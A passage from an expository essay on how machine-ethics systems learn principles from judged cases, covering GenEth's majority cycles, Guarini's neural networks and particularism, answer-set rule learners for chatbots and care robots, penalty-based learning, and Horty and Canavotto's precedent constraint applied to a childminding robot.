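| Notify a nurse | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each ethicist ranks the actions by the duty that he or she considers most important:

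- Autonomy: leave, remind, notify
- Preventing harm: remind, notify, leave
- Sparing distress: notify, leave, remind

Two of the three ethicists prefer leaving her alone to reminding her, two prefer reminding to notifying, and two prefer notifying to leaving her alone. The majority preferences form a cycle, although no individual ethicist's ranking does.

In the table's order of duties, the three positive cases are (1, −2, 1), (1, 1, −2) and (−2, 1, 1). Each passes the plausibility check, and no two conflict. The rule "prefer the action that is better on at least two of the three duties" fits all three, and GenEth could write it as three clauses. The rule never prefers each of two actions to the other, but a robot that used it would have no best action.

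The Andersons assume that a principle's rankings are transitive, which makes the circle a contradiction. If leaving beats reminding and reminding beats notifying, then leaving should beat notifying. That comparison gives (2, −1, −1), which is the third majority verdict with the two actions swapped. Any of GenEth's three repairs would misrepresent these ethicists, who made no mistake. They agree on every feature and score, and disagree only about which duty matters most.

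Larger majorities make circles less likely. An ethicist with a consistent ranking must reject at least one verdict in any circle. When five such ethicists judge every pair of actions and no verdict has more than one dissenter, a circle needs at least five verdicts, so three actions can't form one. With votes of 3–2, as on six of the test questions, three verdicts include six dissents, enough for each ethicist to reject one. The Andersons' eldercare robot chooses among six actions, so with five ethicists only unanimity on every pair would rule out circles altogether.

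An easier precaution is to record who made each judgement, so that GenEth's developers could check each ethicist's verdicts separately. If the pooled verdicts contained a circle that appeared in no single ethicist's verdicts, that would be evidence of disagreement among the ethicists, which by the Andersons' own rule the robot should not settle.

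## Guarini's neural networks and contrasting cases

The Andersons' systems produce a principle that people can read. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, wanted to know whether a machine could learn from judged cases without one. *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (Guarini, 2006) describes a neural network that labels acts of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or not. A neural network is a program built from simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs match the desired ones.

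The idea for Guarini's networks came from the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a prominent defender of moral particularism, which denies that moral judgement depends on general principles. Critics asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, and Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how. Guarini found that such a network could probably label cases, but that revising the labels was harder.

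### Labelling what Jack did to Jill

Each of Guarini's cases describes a single act, which is labelled permissible or impermissible, rather than a preference between two actions. Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description may add motives and consequences. For example, "Jill kills Jack to make money" is labelled impermissible, but the act is labelled permissible if she kills him in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved.

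Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, says that Guarini trained the first network on 22 cases and tested it on 38 more, which it classified relatively well. Wallach gives no error count but says the network could become biased towards one sex unless the training set showed Jack and Jill doing the same things with the same labels. Such a bias breaks Hare's requirement of universalizability, because swapping Jack and Jill should leave the label unchanged.

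In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), Guarini describes a later version of the network, trained on 59 cases and tested on 267. It has eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, which is trained to give 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. The network reads a case one phrase at a time, and another 24 units store the results so far, so that the output can depend on the whole description. Guarini gave each of the two people, two actions, six motives and eight consequences its own list of numbers. Unlike the Andersons' duty scores, these numbers don't encode whether a feature counts for or against an act, so the network has to learn that from the labels.

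The networks learned much better when Guarini trained them to label a case while its phrases were still arriving, instead of only at the end. Some networks that otherwise could not learn the full cases could learn them this way, and the others always learned faster.

Guarini gives no overall error rate for the later network, but he does report its results on a quarter of the test set. In 33 of these cases, one person kills the other and is thereby freed from an imposed burden, and the network labelled all of them impermissible. In the other 33, one person allows the other to die and is freed in the same way, and the network labelled all of them permissible. Guarini had trained it to give these labels, so it made no errors on these 66 cases.

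### Changing one feature at a time

Those two groups provide a contrast, which is a pair of cases that differ in one feature and receive different labels. If Jill may allow Jack to die to be free of a burden but may not kill him for the same reason, the difference between killing and allowing to die matters, at least when the motive is to be free of a burden.

A swapped case can't show this, because it only restates a judgement already given. A contrast requires a second judgement, and that judgement could have gone the other way. MedEthEx's training cases happen to include two contrasts, which are easier to see if every case is written as trying again compared with accepting the refusal:

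| Patient | Harm, benefit, autonomy | Try again? |
|---|---|---|
| Denied his cancer | (2, 2, −2) | yes |
| Believed false rumours | (0, 2, −2) | no |
| Resigned to his facial growth | (0, 4, −2) | yes |

The cancer and rumours cases differ only on harm, so any principle that fits both must depend on harm. The rumours and facial growth cases differ only on benefit, so the principle must depend on benefit too. The swap of the cancer case, (−2, −2, 2), doesn't show that the principle depends on either one, because it changes all three numbers. A minimum of −1 on harm or benefit alone would exclude that swap.

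When two cases differ in one feature and get the same label, the feature may still matter. Guarini's network labels both killing out of revenge and allowing someone to die out of revenge as impermissible, because revenge is enough for that label in either case. Someone who tested only that pair would conclude that the difference between killing and allowing to die doesn't affect the network's labels, but the burden cases show that it does.

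Guarini also used altered cases to find out what the network had learned. It labelled "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence given, impermissible, although he had never trained it on that case. He then replaced the action with a meaningless phrase, leaving only the information that Jill did something to Jack and was freed from an imposed burden. The network labelled that permissible. He concluded that, for the network, killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts for it, and that killing outweighs freedom from a burden when both are present.

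### Can a duty change direction?

Particularists doubt that results like these generalise. *A particularistic moral mind* (Marrone, 2021), a critical article, summarises Dancy as claiming that there are no general moral principles and that acting morally does not consist in applying them. His reason is that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against an act in another. He accepts that a feature usually counts in one direction, but thinks other facts about a case can cancel or reverse its effect.

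Suppose a prison guard suspects, on thin evidence, that a prisoner is hiding a blade. An ethicist narrowly approves a strip search, which might prevent harm but would humiliate the prisoner. Now suppose the guard would also enjoy humiliating him, though the prisoner would never know this. The ethicist may then say that this guard should not do the search because he would enjoy it, even though enjoyment usually counts in favour of an action.

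Suppose searching is scored against not searching on three duties: preventing harm, respecting dignity and giving enjoyment. The scores might be (2, −2, 0) in the original case and (2, −2, 1) in the new one. The two judgements form an a fortiori conflict, so no set of the Andersons' clauses can fit both. An ethicist who enters only the original judgement gets a complete and consistent principle that approves the cruel guard's search. If Dancy is right, a rule that always counts greater fulfilment of a duty in an action's favour has the wrong form, and we can't detect this from a perfect fit to the training cases.

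MedEthEx depends on the same assumption. Its learned rule supports trying again with the cancer patient, (2, 2, −2), but not with the religious patient, (4, 4, −3), because of autonomy. The two cases differ on all three duties, so they are not a contrasting pair. The learner could single out autonomy only because its clauses could not treat preventing more harm as a reason against trying again. A new case could replace that assumption. If the religious patient had instead refused the same antibiotic out of irrational fear, the differences would be (4, 4, −2). If an ethicist then judged that the doctor should try again, this would show that autonomy matters, whichever way the other duties count. The 12 untested MedEthEx verdicts that follow from the training judgements rest on the same assumption.

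Generalists, who think moral judgement rests on principles, reply that the feature was described too coarsely. "Enjoyment" covers both harmless pleasure and pleasure in someone's humiliation. If the ethicist adds a duty to reduce the cruel kind, the new case becomes (2, −2, 0, −1), and a minimum of 0 on the new duty excludes it. GenEth makes the same kind of repair when it adds a feature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives a similar reply for killing, where the generalist replaces "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Particularists answer that even when such a principle gives the right verdict, the features of the particular case, not the principle, make the act right or wrong.

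The generalist's reply works only if the finer description doesn't already contain the verdict. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* points out that if "murder" means wrongful killing, particularists can agree that murder is always wrong, since this doesn't tell anyone which killings are wrong. Splitting enjoyment into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" kinds would be uninformative for the same reason. Pleasure in another person's humiliation is a better feature, because an ethicist could recognise it before judging the search. The reply therefore works for the guard, but generalists need a similar reply for every new exception, and particularists doubt that the exceptions ever run out.

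### A fixed direction with a variable weight

Guarini looks for a position between the two camps. He defends what philosophers call contributory standards, such as "killing counts against an act", which other considerations can outweigh. He discusses two versions. In the weaker one, a consideration always counts in the same direction, but how much it counts can vary. Killing always counts against an act, but planning the killing may make it worse in a bank robbery and less bad in a war of self-defence, where planning can stop the killing from getting out of hand. In the stronger version, the amount is fixed too, as with the fixed weights that the Andersons rejected. The Andersons' clauses are closer to the weaker version, because more autonomy never counts against an action, but how much is enough depends on the other duties.

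Guarini argues that killing counts against an act even when the act is justified. He compares three ways of freeing a crowd trapped in a cave behind a large man stuck in the exit: killing him, wounding him gravely, or asking him to exert himself a little. Even if all three are permissible, killing him is morally much more like wounding him than like asking him to move. Guarini's explanation is that killing and wounding both still count against the act, though saving the crowd outweighs them. If saving so many lives reduced the wrongness of killing to nothing, it would be hard to explain why killing the man is so unlike asking him to move.

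He also argues that a learner needs features that usually count for an act or usually count against it. If killing had no such tendency outside the cases already judged, those cases would not help with a new one, and the learner would have to store every verdict separately. This argument counts against extreme forms of particularism but not against Dancy's, since Dancy accepts that features have a usual direction. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can state when a feature stops counting in its usual way. Guarini thinks a standard is useful only if the list of those conditions is "surveyable", meaning short enough for people to reason with.

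The network gives Guarini's position only modest support. Features such as killing and revenge generally move a case towards impermissible, while self-defence and relieving extreme suffering move it towards permissible. But Guarini chose the labels, and a network with hidden units can learn that a feature's effect reverses in some cases if the labels require it. The consistent effects are therefore evidence about how he judges killing, and he accepts that more complex cases may not show the same pattern.

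### Why revising is harder than labelling

As Wallach describes the 2006 results, the network could not derive a principle or give a reason for a label, and Guarini thought fuller artificial moral agents would need to do so. His later work explains the difficulty through an example by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up to find that strangers have connected you to a violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compares this to pregnancy after rape and argues that if you may disconnect yourself, abortion is permissible in such a pregnancy. Some people who at first approved of disconnecting but condemned the abortion have changed their minds after hearing the comparison.

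The network's labels match those people's original views. One case it labels impermissible is "Jill kills Jack to obtain freedom from imposed burden", with the further results that Jill avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. However, Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, found that the case's pattern of activity in the hidden units was closer to those of permissible cases than to those of impermissible ones. He suggests that freedom from the burden outweighs killing in the hidden units, but the connections to the output reverse this. In a person, a mismatch like this might explain why one judgement is more open to revision than another.

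The result depends partly on Guarini's use of Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how spread out a group is. In one dimension, a case might be three units from the centre of a group whose typical spread is three, and two units from the centre of a group whose spread is one. Its distances are then 1 and 2, so it counts as closer to the first group even though that group's centre is further away. Jill's case may count as closer to the permissible cases partly because they are more varied. Guarini says he is not committed to this measure.

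People who approve of disconnecting the violinist but condemn the abortion do not contradict themselves, since the cases are different. Guarini calls their position incoherent, rather than inconsistent, if they accept that the cases are morally similar and can't cite a difference that justifies the different verdicts. They could answer that abortion is killing, while disconnecting the violinist is only allowing him to die. Contrasting the cases can identify that difference but can't establish whether it justifies the different verdicts. To argue that it does, they have to make a claim about killing that applies beyond these two cases, which is a contributory standard.

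This is roughly Guarini's own conclusion. A network, or a person making a quick judgement, can label cases without stating any principle, because the standards are implicit in the connections. Revising a judgement by argument requires people to state some of those standards. He thinks particularists underestimate such principles, but he doesn't think they need to be free of exceptions. That view goes back to *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996).

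Revision is even harder when it requires a new concept. Someone who knows that rape and slavery are both wrong may see no other similarity between them until they learn the concept of autonomy, and then see at once that both violate it. Guarini's network would need retraining on redescribed cases, perhaps the whole set, and he doubts that this could explain such a sudden change in a person. GenEth can add autonomy as a duty and learn new clauses from a few rescored cases. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini grants that the Andersons' medical principle is short enough for people to reason with, but notes that it covers a very limited domain.

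## Rule learners that admit exceptions and conflicting cases

Particularists doubt that anyone can list every exception to a moral principle. One response is to write rules that allow for exceptions. The computer scientists Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and Francesca Lisi used this approach to learn ethical rules for customer-service chatbots, and Dyoub and Costantini later applied it to care robots. People can read such rules, as they can the Andersons' principles, and the rules can fit judgements that no set of the Andersons' clauses can. But because the learner can fit more judgements, it detects fewer conflicts among them.

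### Rules that hold unless something is shown

The rules are written in answer set programming, a logic in which "not" means "cannot be shown". *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2018) gives the example of a rule that a bird can fly unless it is abnormal. If a program contains this rule and only the fact that Pip is a bird, it follows that Pip can fly. If the fact that Pip is abnormal is added, that conclusion no longer follows.

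When several rules contain "not", their conclusions can depend on one another, so the program tests guesses. It assumes that a set of statements is true and deletes every rule that requires one of them to be unprovable. It then drops the "not" conditions from the remaining rules and derives what follows. If the result is exactly the set it started with, that set is an answer set. Some sets of rules have no answer set, and others have more than one. For example, the rules "heads if not tails" and "tails if not heads" have two answer sets, one containing only heads and the other only tails.

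The Andersons' clauses have no such "unless", so they cannot permit the prison guard's search and also forbid the same search by a guard who would enjoy it. A rule that permits the search unless the guard would enjoy it fits both judgements. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) choose answer set programming because they regard ethical rules as defaults, meaning rules that allow exceptions.

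### What a chatbot may claim

Their chatbot starts with a few handwritten rules, such as one saying that giving customers incorrect information is unethical. A trainer then types in customers' questions and possible answers, and labels each answer unethical or not. As in Guarini's work, each case is a single labelled act, so negative examples can't be produced by swapping two actions and the trainer has to supply them. Because the program is learning what "unethical" means, unethical answers are the positive examples and acceptable answers are the negative ones.

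Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, work through six cases about sales claims:

| Case | Facts recorded about the answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence supports it (a product sold as a healthy way to lose weight) | unethical |
| 2 | Evidence supports it | acceptable |
| 3 | It exploits emotions and spreads a false belief (customers will get fat without the product) | unethical |
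| 4 | It exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | acceptable |
| 5 | It does neither | acceptable |
| 6 | It exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical |

The learning program, ILED, processes the cases one at a time. From Case 1 it stores a detailed rule containing all the relevant facts, but it adopts the shortest version, that every answer the chatbot gives a customer is unethical. This fits the only example so far. Case 2 is a counterexample, so ILED adds a condition from the detailed rule. An answer is now unethical if no evidence supports it.

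That rule misses Case 3, where the record does not mention evidence. The published table nevertheless leaves the rule unchanged at this point and adds a second clause only after Case 4:

*An answer is unethical if no evidence supports it, or if it spreads a false belief.*

Treating missing evidence as "no evidence", as is usual in answer set programming, would not fix the table. The old rule would then cover Case 3, but the new one would condemn Cases 4 and 5, whose records do not mention evidence either. The trainer therefore has to enter "no evidence" as a fact, and the new rule contains no exception of the kind that motivated the choice of logic.

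The two-clause rule fits all six cases. So does a rule whose second clause applies only when an answer both spreads a false belief and exploits emotions. The two rules differ on a false claim that doesn't exploit emotions, but none of the six cases includes one. The handwritten rule about incorrect information would catch such a claim only if someone also recorded it as incorrect.

Case 4 also conflicts with the researchers' stated view of manipulation. Dyoub and colleagues write that it is unethical to manipulate customers by evoking fear or sadness, yet the trainer accepts an answer that exploits emotions. The learned rule would let a chatbot frighten customers to any degree, provided its claims were true and supported. The program cannot detect this conflict because its examples do not include the researchers' view.

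Dyoub and colleagues report running ILED on "a small set of examples". They don't give the number of examples or the rule's accuracy on new answers, and they leave a trial in real chats to future work.

### Insulin and the burden of proof

*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) gives an example that does use an exception. Carla, who lives in a care home, asks a robot called Hal to take insulin for her from another resident, Dave. Hal consults a human teacher. The training data contain six situations. The teacher labels taking the insulin acceptable in the three where its owner is recorded as not diabetic, and unethical in the three with no such record. The learned rule is that taking a person's insulin is unethical unless that person is known not to be diabetic.

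Under the rule, Hal must leave Dave's insulin alone if he knows nothing about Dave's health. A rule that forbade taking insulin only from people known to be diabetic would let him take it. This difference is a good reason to use defaults. It also partly answers an argument in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 collection of workshop papers, that exceptions don't require a special logic if they are just judgements about context, because ethical principles already take context into account. That is true when the robot knows the context. When it doesn't, somebody has to decide what it should do, and "unless shown" is a convenient way to record the decision.

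Diabetes was the only feature the learner could use, so the rule does not depend on whether Dave agrees to give up his insulin. If Hal treats anything that no rule condemns as acceptable, he may take insulin from any non-diabetic resident without asking.

The paper's other rule, also learned from six situations, is that going out is unethical for a resident who has COVID-19. Dyoub and colleagues imagine Hal applying it to Sara, who wants to go to the gym and tested positive two days ago. But the rule requires a positive result at the time of the outing, so Hal also needs an assumption about how long a positive result lasts. In the training data, a resident who is positive at one time may go out at the next. Dyoub and colleagues report no accuracy test for either rule, and they name the scarcity of training examples as one of the project's challenges.

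Programs from 2025 and 2026 that learn ethical rules are hard to find. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) also concerns a healthcare robot, but it translates rules that people have already written into a logic in which conditions can hold to a degree. That could help with borderline cases, though the program does not learn the rules from judgements.

### Reporting that no rule fits

Two trainers will eventually label the same answer differently. The strictest response is to stop and report that no rule fits. *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts* (Wang, Li and Bao, 2024) explains why the rule learner ILED, which is meant to satisfy every example, fails in this case. ILED can repair a rule only by adding a condition from the stored facts, and no condition can separate two examples that have the same facts.

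A bare report of failure shows that the examples conflict, but not how seriously. One bad pair among 1,000 examples produces the same message as 1,000 random labels, and the user has to find the pair.

A more informative program would check for particular obstacles before it started learning. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models*, prove when this is possible for possibilistic programs, in which each rule has a level of certainty. Their examples are medical rather than ethical. One rule might be that medicine A relieves vomiting with certainty 0.7, and a positive example is a full description of a patient that should be one of the program's answer sets. Some rules are given in advance as background. A set of further rules that produces every positive example and no negative one exists exactly when four conditions hold:

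- No positive example contains all the statements in another, whatever their certainties, because a program's answer sets never contain one another.
- Applying the background rules to a positive example adds no statement to it and raises no certainty. If the background establishes a statement with certainty 0.8, no positive example can give it only 0.5.
- The negative examples leave the background some way to be extended. This condition fails only if the background forces every statement to be true and the negative examples exclude every assignment of certainties that the background allows.
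- No example is both positive and negative.

A program can check the first, second and fourth conditions example by example and show the user which one fails. The last condition rules out contradictions in the ordinary sense. The theorem serves the same purpose for these programs as the test on sums of duty differences does for the Andersons' clauses.

However, passing all four conditions is weak evidence that the rules are good. The theorem sets no limit on how specific a rule may be, and its proof constructs rules that derive each positive example from the absence of everything the example leaves out, which nearly memorises the examples. A learner whose rules can use only a few conditions, like Dyoub's, may find no fitting rule even when all four of the theorem's conditions hold.

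### Adding an exception

An exception can resolve an a fortiori conflict without a new feature, because the two cases already differ. The Andersons' clauses can fit 18 of the 64 ways to answer the six driving cases. A learner that could attach exceptions to its clauses could fit all 64, since no two of those cases have the same duty differences, even after swapping. It would accept the answer that a car should take over from a driver who is only changing lanes, and would still fit every case.

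An "unless" clause in a learned rule may come from careful thought, as in the insulin example, but it may also come from a trainer's mistake or from one trainer taking over from another. In each case, it looks to the user like the result of careful thought.

If cases have identical facts, an exception has to refer to something else, and the worst choice would be the example itself ("unless the resident is Dave at three o'clock"). Dyoub and colleagues prevent this by specifying in advance which conditions a rule can contain. Their rules can refer to any person at any time but cannot single out a particular person or time, and this restriction largely keeps the rules general.

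### Accepting an error at a cost

Law, Russo and Broda allow the learner to get some examples wrong. Each example has a penalty, and the learner looks for the set of rules with the lowest total cost:

cost = length of the rules + penalties of the examples they get wrong

The rules must get an example right if its penalty is infinite, but if the penalty is finite, the learner can incur it instead of lengthening the rules to fit the example.

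The sales claims show how much depends on the penalties. Suppose a rule's length is the number of its conditions plus one for its conclusion. Each clause must include the condition that the item is an answer, and may add any of three others: that no evidence supports it, that it exploits emotions, and that it spreads a false belief. If every example has the same penalty, the costs are as follows:

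| An answer is unethical if | Length | Errors | Cost at penalty 1 | Cost at penalty 2 | Cost at penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no rules) | 0 | 3 | **3** | 6 | 12 |
| it spreads a false belief | 3 | 1 | 4 | **5** | 7 |
| no evidence supports it, or it spreads a false belief | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | **6** |

At a penalty of 1, the best rule set is empty, so the chatbot may say anything. At 2, the learner treats the unsupported weight-loss claim as an error, though nobody has contradicted that judgement. The learner selects the full rule only when the penalty is above 3. With hundreds of examples, these effects would mostly disappear for common cases but remain for rare ones. Law and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest higher penalties for the less common kind of example, since the learner may otherwise treat all of them as noise. In ethics, the rare examples can matter most, such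 as the infected resident who has to go out to reach a hospital.

Law and colleagues have good evidence that the method copes with random mistakes. They trained their system to recognise graphs with a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Even with 20% of the training labels wrong, it was well over 90% accurate. But the researchers could check every graph against a mathematical definition, and they had chosen the wrong labels at random. Ethicists who disagree have no such definition to consult, and people who share a prejudice make the same mistake repeatedly. A learner that minimises its total penalty will then learn the prejudice and discard the judgements that conflict with it.

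Wang and colleagues' system scores a rule by subtracting the number of examples that conflict with it from the number that support it, and keeps the rule with the higher score. They tested it on a chatbot for teenagers' mental health, using a single message in which a teenager expresses a wish to die. Some suggested responses were to restrain the teenager, and others were to encourage the plan. The restraining rule scored higher, which Wang and colleagues count as a success because it agrees with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. But the system didn't use that law to choose the rule, and it would have kept the encouraging rule if malicious suggestions had outnumbered the others. An infinite penalty for conflicting with even one restraining example would have been safer.

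The larger tests used data unrelated to ethics. With 1,000 examples from a video dataset, the system's F1 score on new examples fell from 0.93 to 0.66 as the share of conflicting examples rose from 0.1% to 1%. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. The system still scored much higher than two simpler repairs to ILED.

When a learner uses penalties, a user who sees only the final rules cannot tell which judgements it overruled, or whether the judgements were unanimous or a large minority disagreed. This is easy to fix, because the program already has to identify the examples it gets wrong to calculate the total penalty, and could show the user the list. If every penalty is finite, though, the program will never report that no rule fits, because every set of rules has a finite total penalty and counts as a solution, however badly the examples conflict.

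Researchers in other fields still use this scheme. For example, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) applies the same finite and infinite penalties to learning from noisy data.

### Searching for counterexamples

A program usually can't find the best-scoring set of rules by trying every possible set, because there are far too many. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (Law, 2021) describes a faster method. The program proposes the best-scoring set that its current constraints allow, then looks for a training example that those rules get wrong. It works out a constraint that any set of rules must meet to get that example right, and repeats the process with that constraint added.

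The sales claims are small enough to follow by hand. With three optional conditions there are eight possible clauses, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of clauses. Suppose every example has an infinite penalty. A search might go like this:

| Proposed rule: an answer is unethical if | Case it gets wrong | New constraint | Sets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no rules) | 1 | include a clause that covers Case 1 | 192 |
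| it is an answer | 2 | leave out that clause | 64 |
| no evidence supports it | 3 | include a clause about emotions, false beliefs or both | 56 |
| no evidence supports it, or it exploits emotions | 4 | leave out the clause about emotions alone | 24 |
| no evidence supports it, or it spreads a false belief | none | | |

When a proposed rule fails, the program excludes a whole class of rules along with it. The program also reconsiders the full set of rules each time, instead of adding to the old set. This matters when rules contain "not", because a new rule can establish an exception that undoes a verdict the old rules got right.

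With finite penalties, the program can incur the penalty for an error instead of meeting the constraint, and it then looks only for errors it hasn't yet counted. To save time, it can check whether other examples require the same constraint, so that any rule breaking it incurs all their penalties at once. In a test with 120 graphs, 5% of them mislabelled, an earlier version of Law's software did not finish within 30 minutes, while the fastest new version took about 22 seconds.

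Law proves that the search always ends, either by returning a set of rules with the lowest possible cost or by reporting that no set gets right every example with an infinite penalty. The proof assumes a finite number of examples and a program that stays finite when its variables are replaced with particular people, times and so on. It also assumes that each new constraint excludes the rules that have just failed without excluding any that get the example right. In practice, the computer also needs enough time and memory.

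This guarantee is stronger than any published for GenEth, but "optimal" means only that the rules score best among those the designers allowed, given the penalties they chose. For example, with a penalty of 1 for the sales claims, the optimal result is a chatbot with no ethical rules.

The counterexamples also come only from the training data. GenEth prompts an ethicist for new cases, while this search stops once its rule fits the cases it already has. In the sales example, 24 sets of clauses fit all six cases, but many of the clauses are redundant, so there are only two different rules. Under one, every false claim is wrong. Under the other, a supported false claim is wrong only if it also exploits emotions. The search returns the first because it is one condition shorter. A program could instead compare the two rules, find that they give different verdicts on a supported false claim that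 doesn't exploit emotions, and prompt the trainer to judge that case.

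## Precedent systems that forbid contradicting earlier decisions

A learner that minimises penalties can ignore judgements that don't fit, without reporting that it has done so. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, by contrast, judges decide one case at a time, without a complete set of rules, and each decision has to be consistent with the earlier ones. Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty, philosophers at the University of Maryland, proposed in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022) that machines could acquire norms in the same way.

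The proposal builds on Horty's theory of precedent. Horty argued in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) that courts build up a shared ranking of reasons more than they create and modify rules, and that this process is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". For a machine, this would mean that many people could each settle the questions that reach them, and nobody would have to write or learn a general principle. Canavotto suggested using the idea in a robot that looks after children, in a talk summarized in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues' report on a 2023 seminar.

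### Facts, reasons and outcomes

In Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), a factor is a relevant fact that favours one of two sides. In court the sides are the plaintiff and the defendant, and for a childminder they might be letting a child do something and refusing. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A case consists of a situation (the factors present), an outcome, and a reason from the situation that justifies the outcome. The Andersons' cases don't include a reason, because their ethicists record which action is preferable but not which feature decided it.

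In an invented example, children ask the robot whether they can cycle to the park. Two factors favour letting a child go: a parent has promised, and a friend is waiting. Two favour refusing: it is getting dark, and the child has a cold. The robot phones a parent about each of the first two requests.

| Decision | For going | Against going | Outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother, about Mia | promise | cold | go | promise |
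| Father, about Leo | promise, friend waiting | dark | refuse | dark |

Each decision ranks the reason given above everything on the losing side. The mother has ranked a promise above a cold. The father has ranked darkness above a promise, a waiting friend, and both together. Adding factors to a winning reason never weakens it, so he has also ranked darkness plus a cold above a promise plus a waiting friend.

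A set of cases is inconsistent if its decisions rank one reason both above and below another. These two decisions are consistent, so under Horty's constraint the robot may make a new decision only if adding it keeps the set consistent.

### One request settled, another left open

Now Mia asks again. A parent has promised, but it is getting dark and she has a cold. Nobody has decided a case with these facts. The robot has to refuse, because letting her go on account of the promise would rank the promise above darkness, and the father has already ranked them the other way. Its reason for refusing must include the dark, because refusing because of the cold alone would rank a cold above a promise, which contradicts the mother's decision.

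A program that looked only for earlier cases with the same facts would have found nothing wrong with letting Mia go. The precedent test finds a conflict because Leo had a stronger case than Mia and his father still refused. Leo had the same promise, a friend was waiting for him too, and he had no cold. GenEth's published checks can miss this kind of conflict, which is called an a fortiori conflict.

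Suppose the next child has a cold and a friend waiting, it is daylight, and no one has promised anything. The parents have never decided whether a waiting friend outweighs a cold, so the robot may decide either way. It could also phone a parent, whose answer would then settle the matter for later requests. Phoning seems the better policy, because if the robot decides for itself and stores the result, its guess will bind later decisions just as a parent's judgement does.

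The test takes little computation. Two cases with opposite outcomes conflict exactly when the reason given for each decision was also present in the other case, so the robot can check a new decision by comparing it once with each earlier decision that went the other way.

The reason given also determines which later cases a decision binds. Suppose Leo had a cold too, but his father mentioned only the dark. Later a child without a cold asks to go out in the dark, and a parent has promised her she could. There are fewer reasons to refuse her than there were to refuse Leo, but his father ranked darkness alone above a promise, so the robot still has to refuse. A more cautious theory, the result model, ignores stated reasons. *A Bayesian View of the Result Model* explains that, under this theory, a precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. The robot could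 then let her go, because the case for refusing her is weaker than the case for refusing Leo.

Under Horty's model, a parent who mentions fewer factors binds the robot in more situations. That is reasonable for judges, who write careful opinions and know that others will rely on them, but risky for a parent who gives a quick reason like "no, it's dark" while cooking dinner.

The test can miss circular rankings. Four decisions, each about a situation with only two factors, could rank a promise above a cold, a cold above a waiting friend, a friend above darkness, and darkness above a promise. No two of them contradict each other, so the set is consistent by definition, yet the four factors cannot be ordered by weight. Such a circle can leave the Andersons' eldercare robot with no best action. It is less of a problem for the childminder, because the childminder only chooses between two outcomes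 and Canavotto proves that at least one is always open to it.

### When the parents have already disagreed

Suppose that a week after the first two decisions, the mother lets a third child, Zoe, go out in the dark because of a promise. She has ranked a promise above darkness, and the father has ranked them the other way round, so the set of decisions is now inconsistent. If the original constraint were applied literally, the robot could not answer any request, even one made at noon, because no decision it could add would make the set consistent again.

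Horty sketched a solution to this in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), and Canavotto worked out its consequences. The robot may not add inconsistencies, but it need not remove existing ones. When the set is consistent to begin with, this gives the same results as the original constraint.

She restates the rule using two kinds of earlier case. A defeater of a proposed decision is an earlier case with the opposite outcome, where the reason for each decision was also present in the other's situation. A supporter is an earlier case with the same outcome, whose reason is included in the new reason and whose situation contained every factor that now favors the opposite outcome. The constraint forbids a decision exactly when it has a defeater and no supporter.

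The robot has to refuse Mia's second request, even though the parents have contradicted each other about promises and darkness. The father's refusal of Leo defeats a decision to let her go, and neither Zoe's case nor Mia's first case supports that decision, because Zoe had no cold and it was not dark the first time Mia asked. Canavotto's own example has the same structure. A man who has moved abroad wants to pay income tax there, and two precedents conflict over whether a permanent job abroad outweighs having spent only a month there. He loses anyway, because he still owns a house at home and the woman who won in one of those precedents did not.

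The constraint always leaves at least one decision open. Suppose it forbids letting a child go, even when the robot cites everything in favour, and also forbids refusing, even when the robot cites everything against. Forbidding refusal requires a defeater, which is an earlier case where a parent let a child go. The parent's reason in that case must be present now, and everything that now counts against going must have been present then. But a case that meets these two conditions also supports letting the child go now, so the constraint cannot forbid that decision.

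The restated rule also requires far fewer comparisons. If there are ten factors on each side, checking the original definition directly means comparing 2²⁰ (about a million) pairs of opposing reasons. Looking for defeaters and supporters takes at most 150 comparisons when there are 50 earlier decisions for each outcome.

### Four ways to settle an open question

The difficult request is exactly like Zoe's, with only a promise and darkness. Her case supports letting the child go and Leo's defeats it, while the reverse holds for refusing. The constraint therefore permits either letting the child go or refusing.

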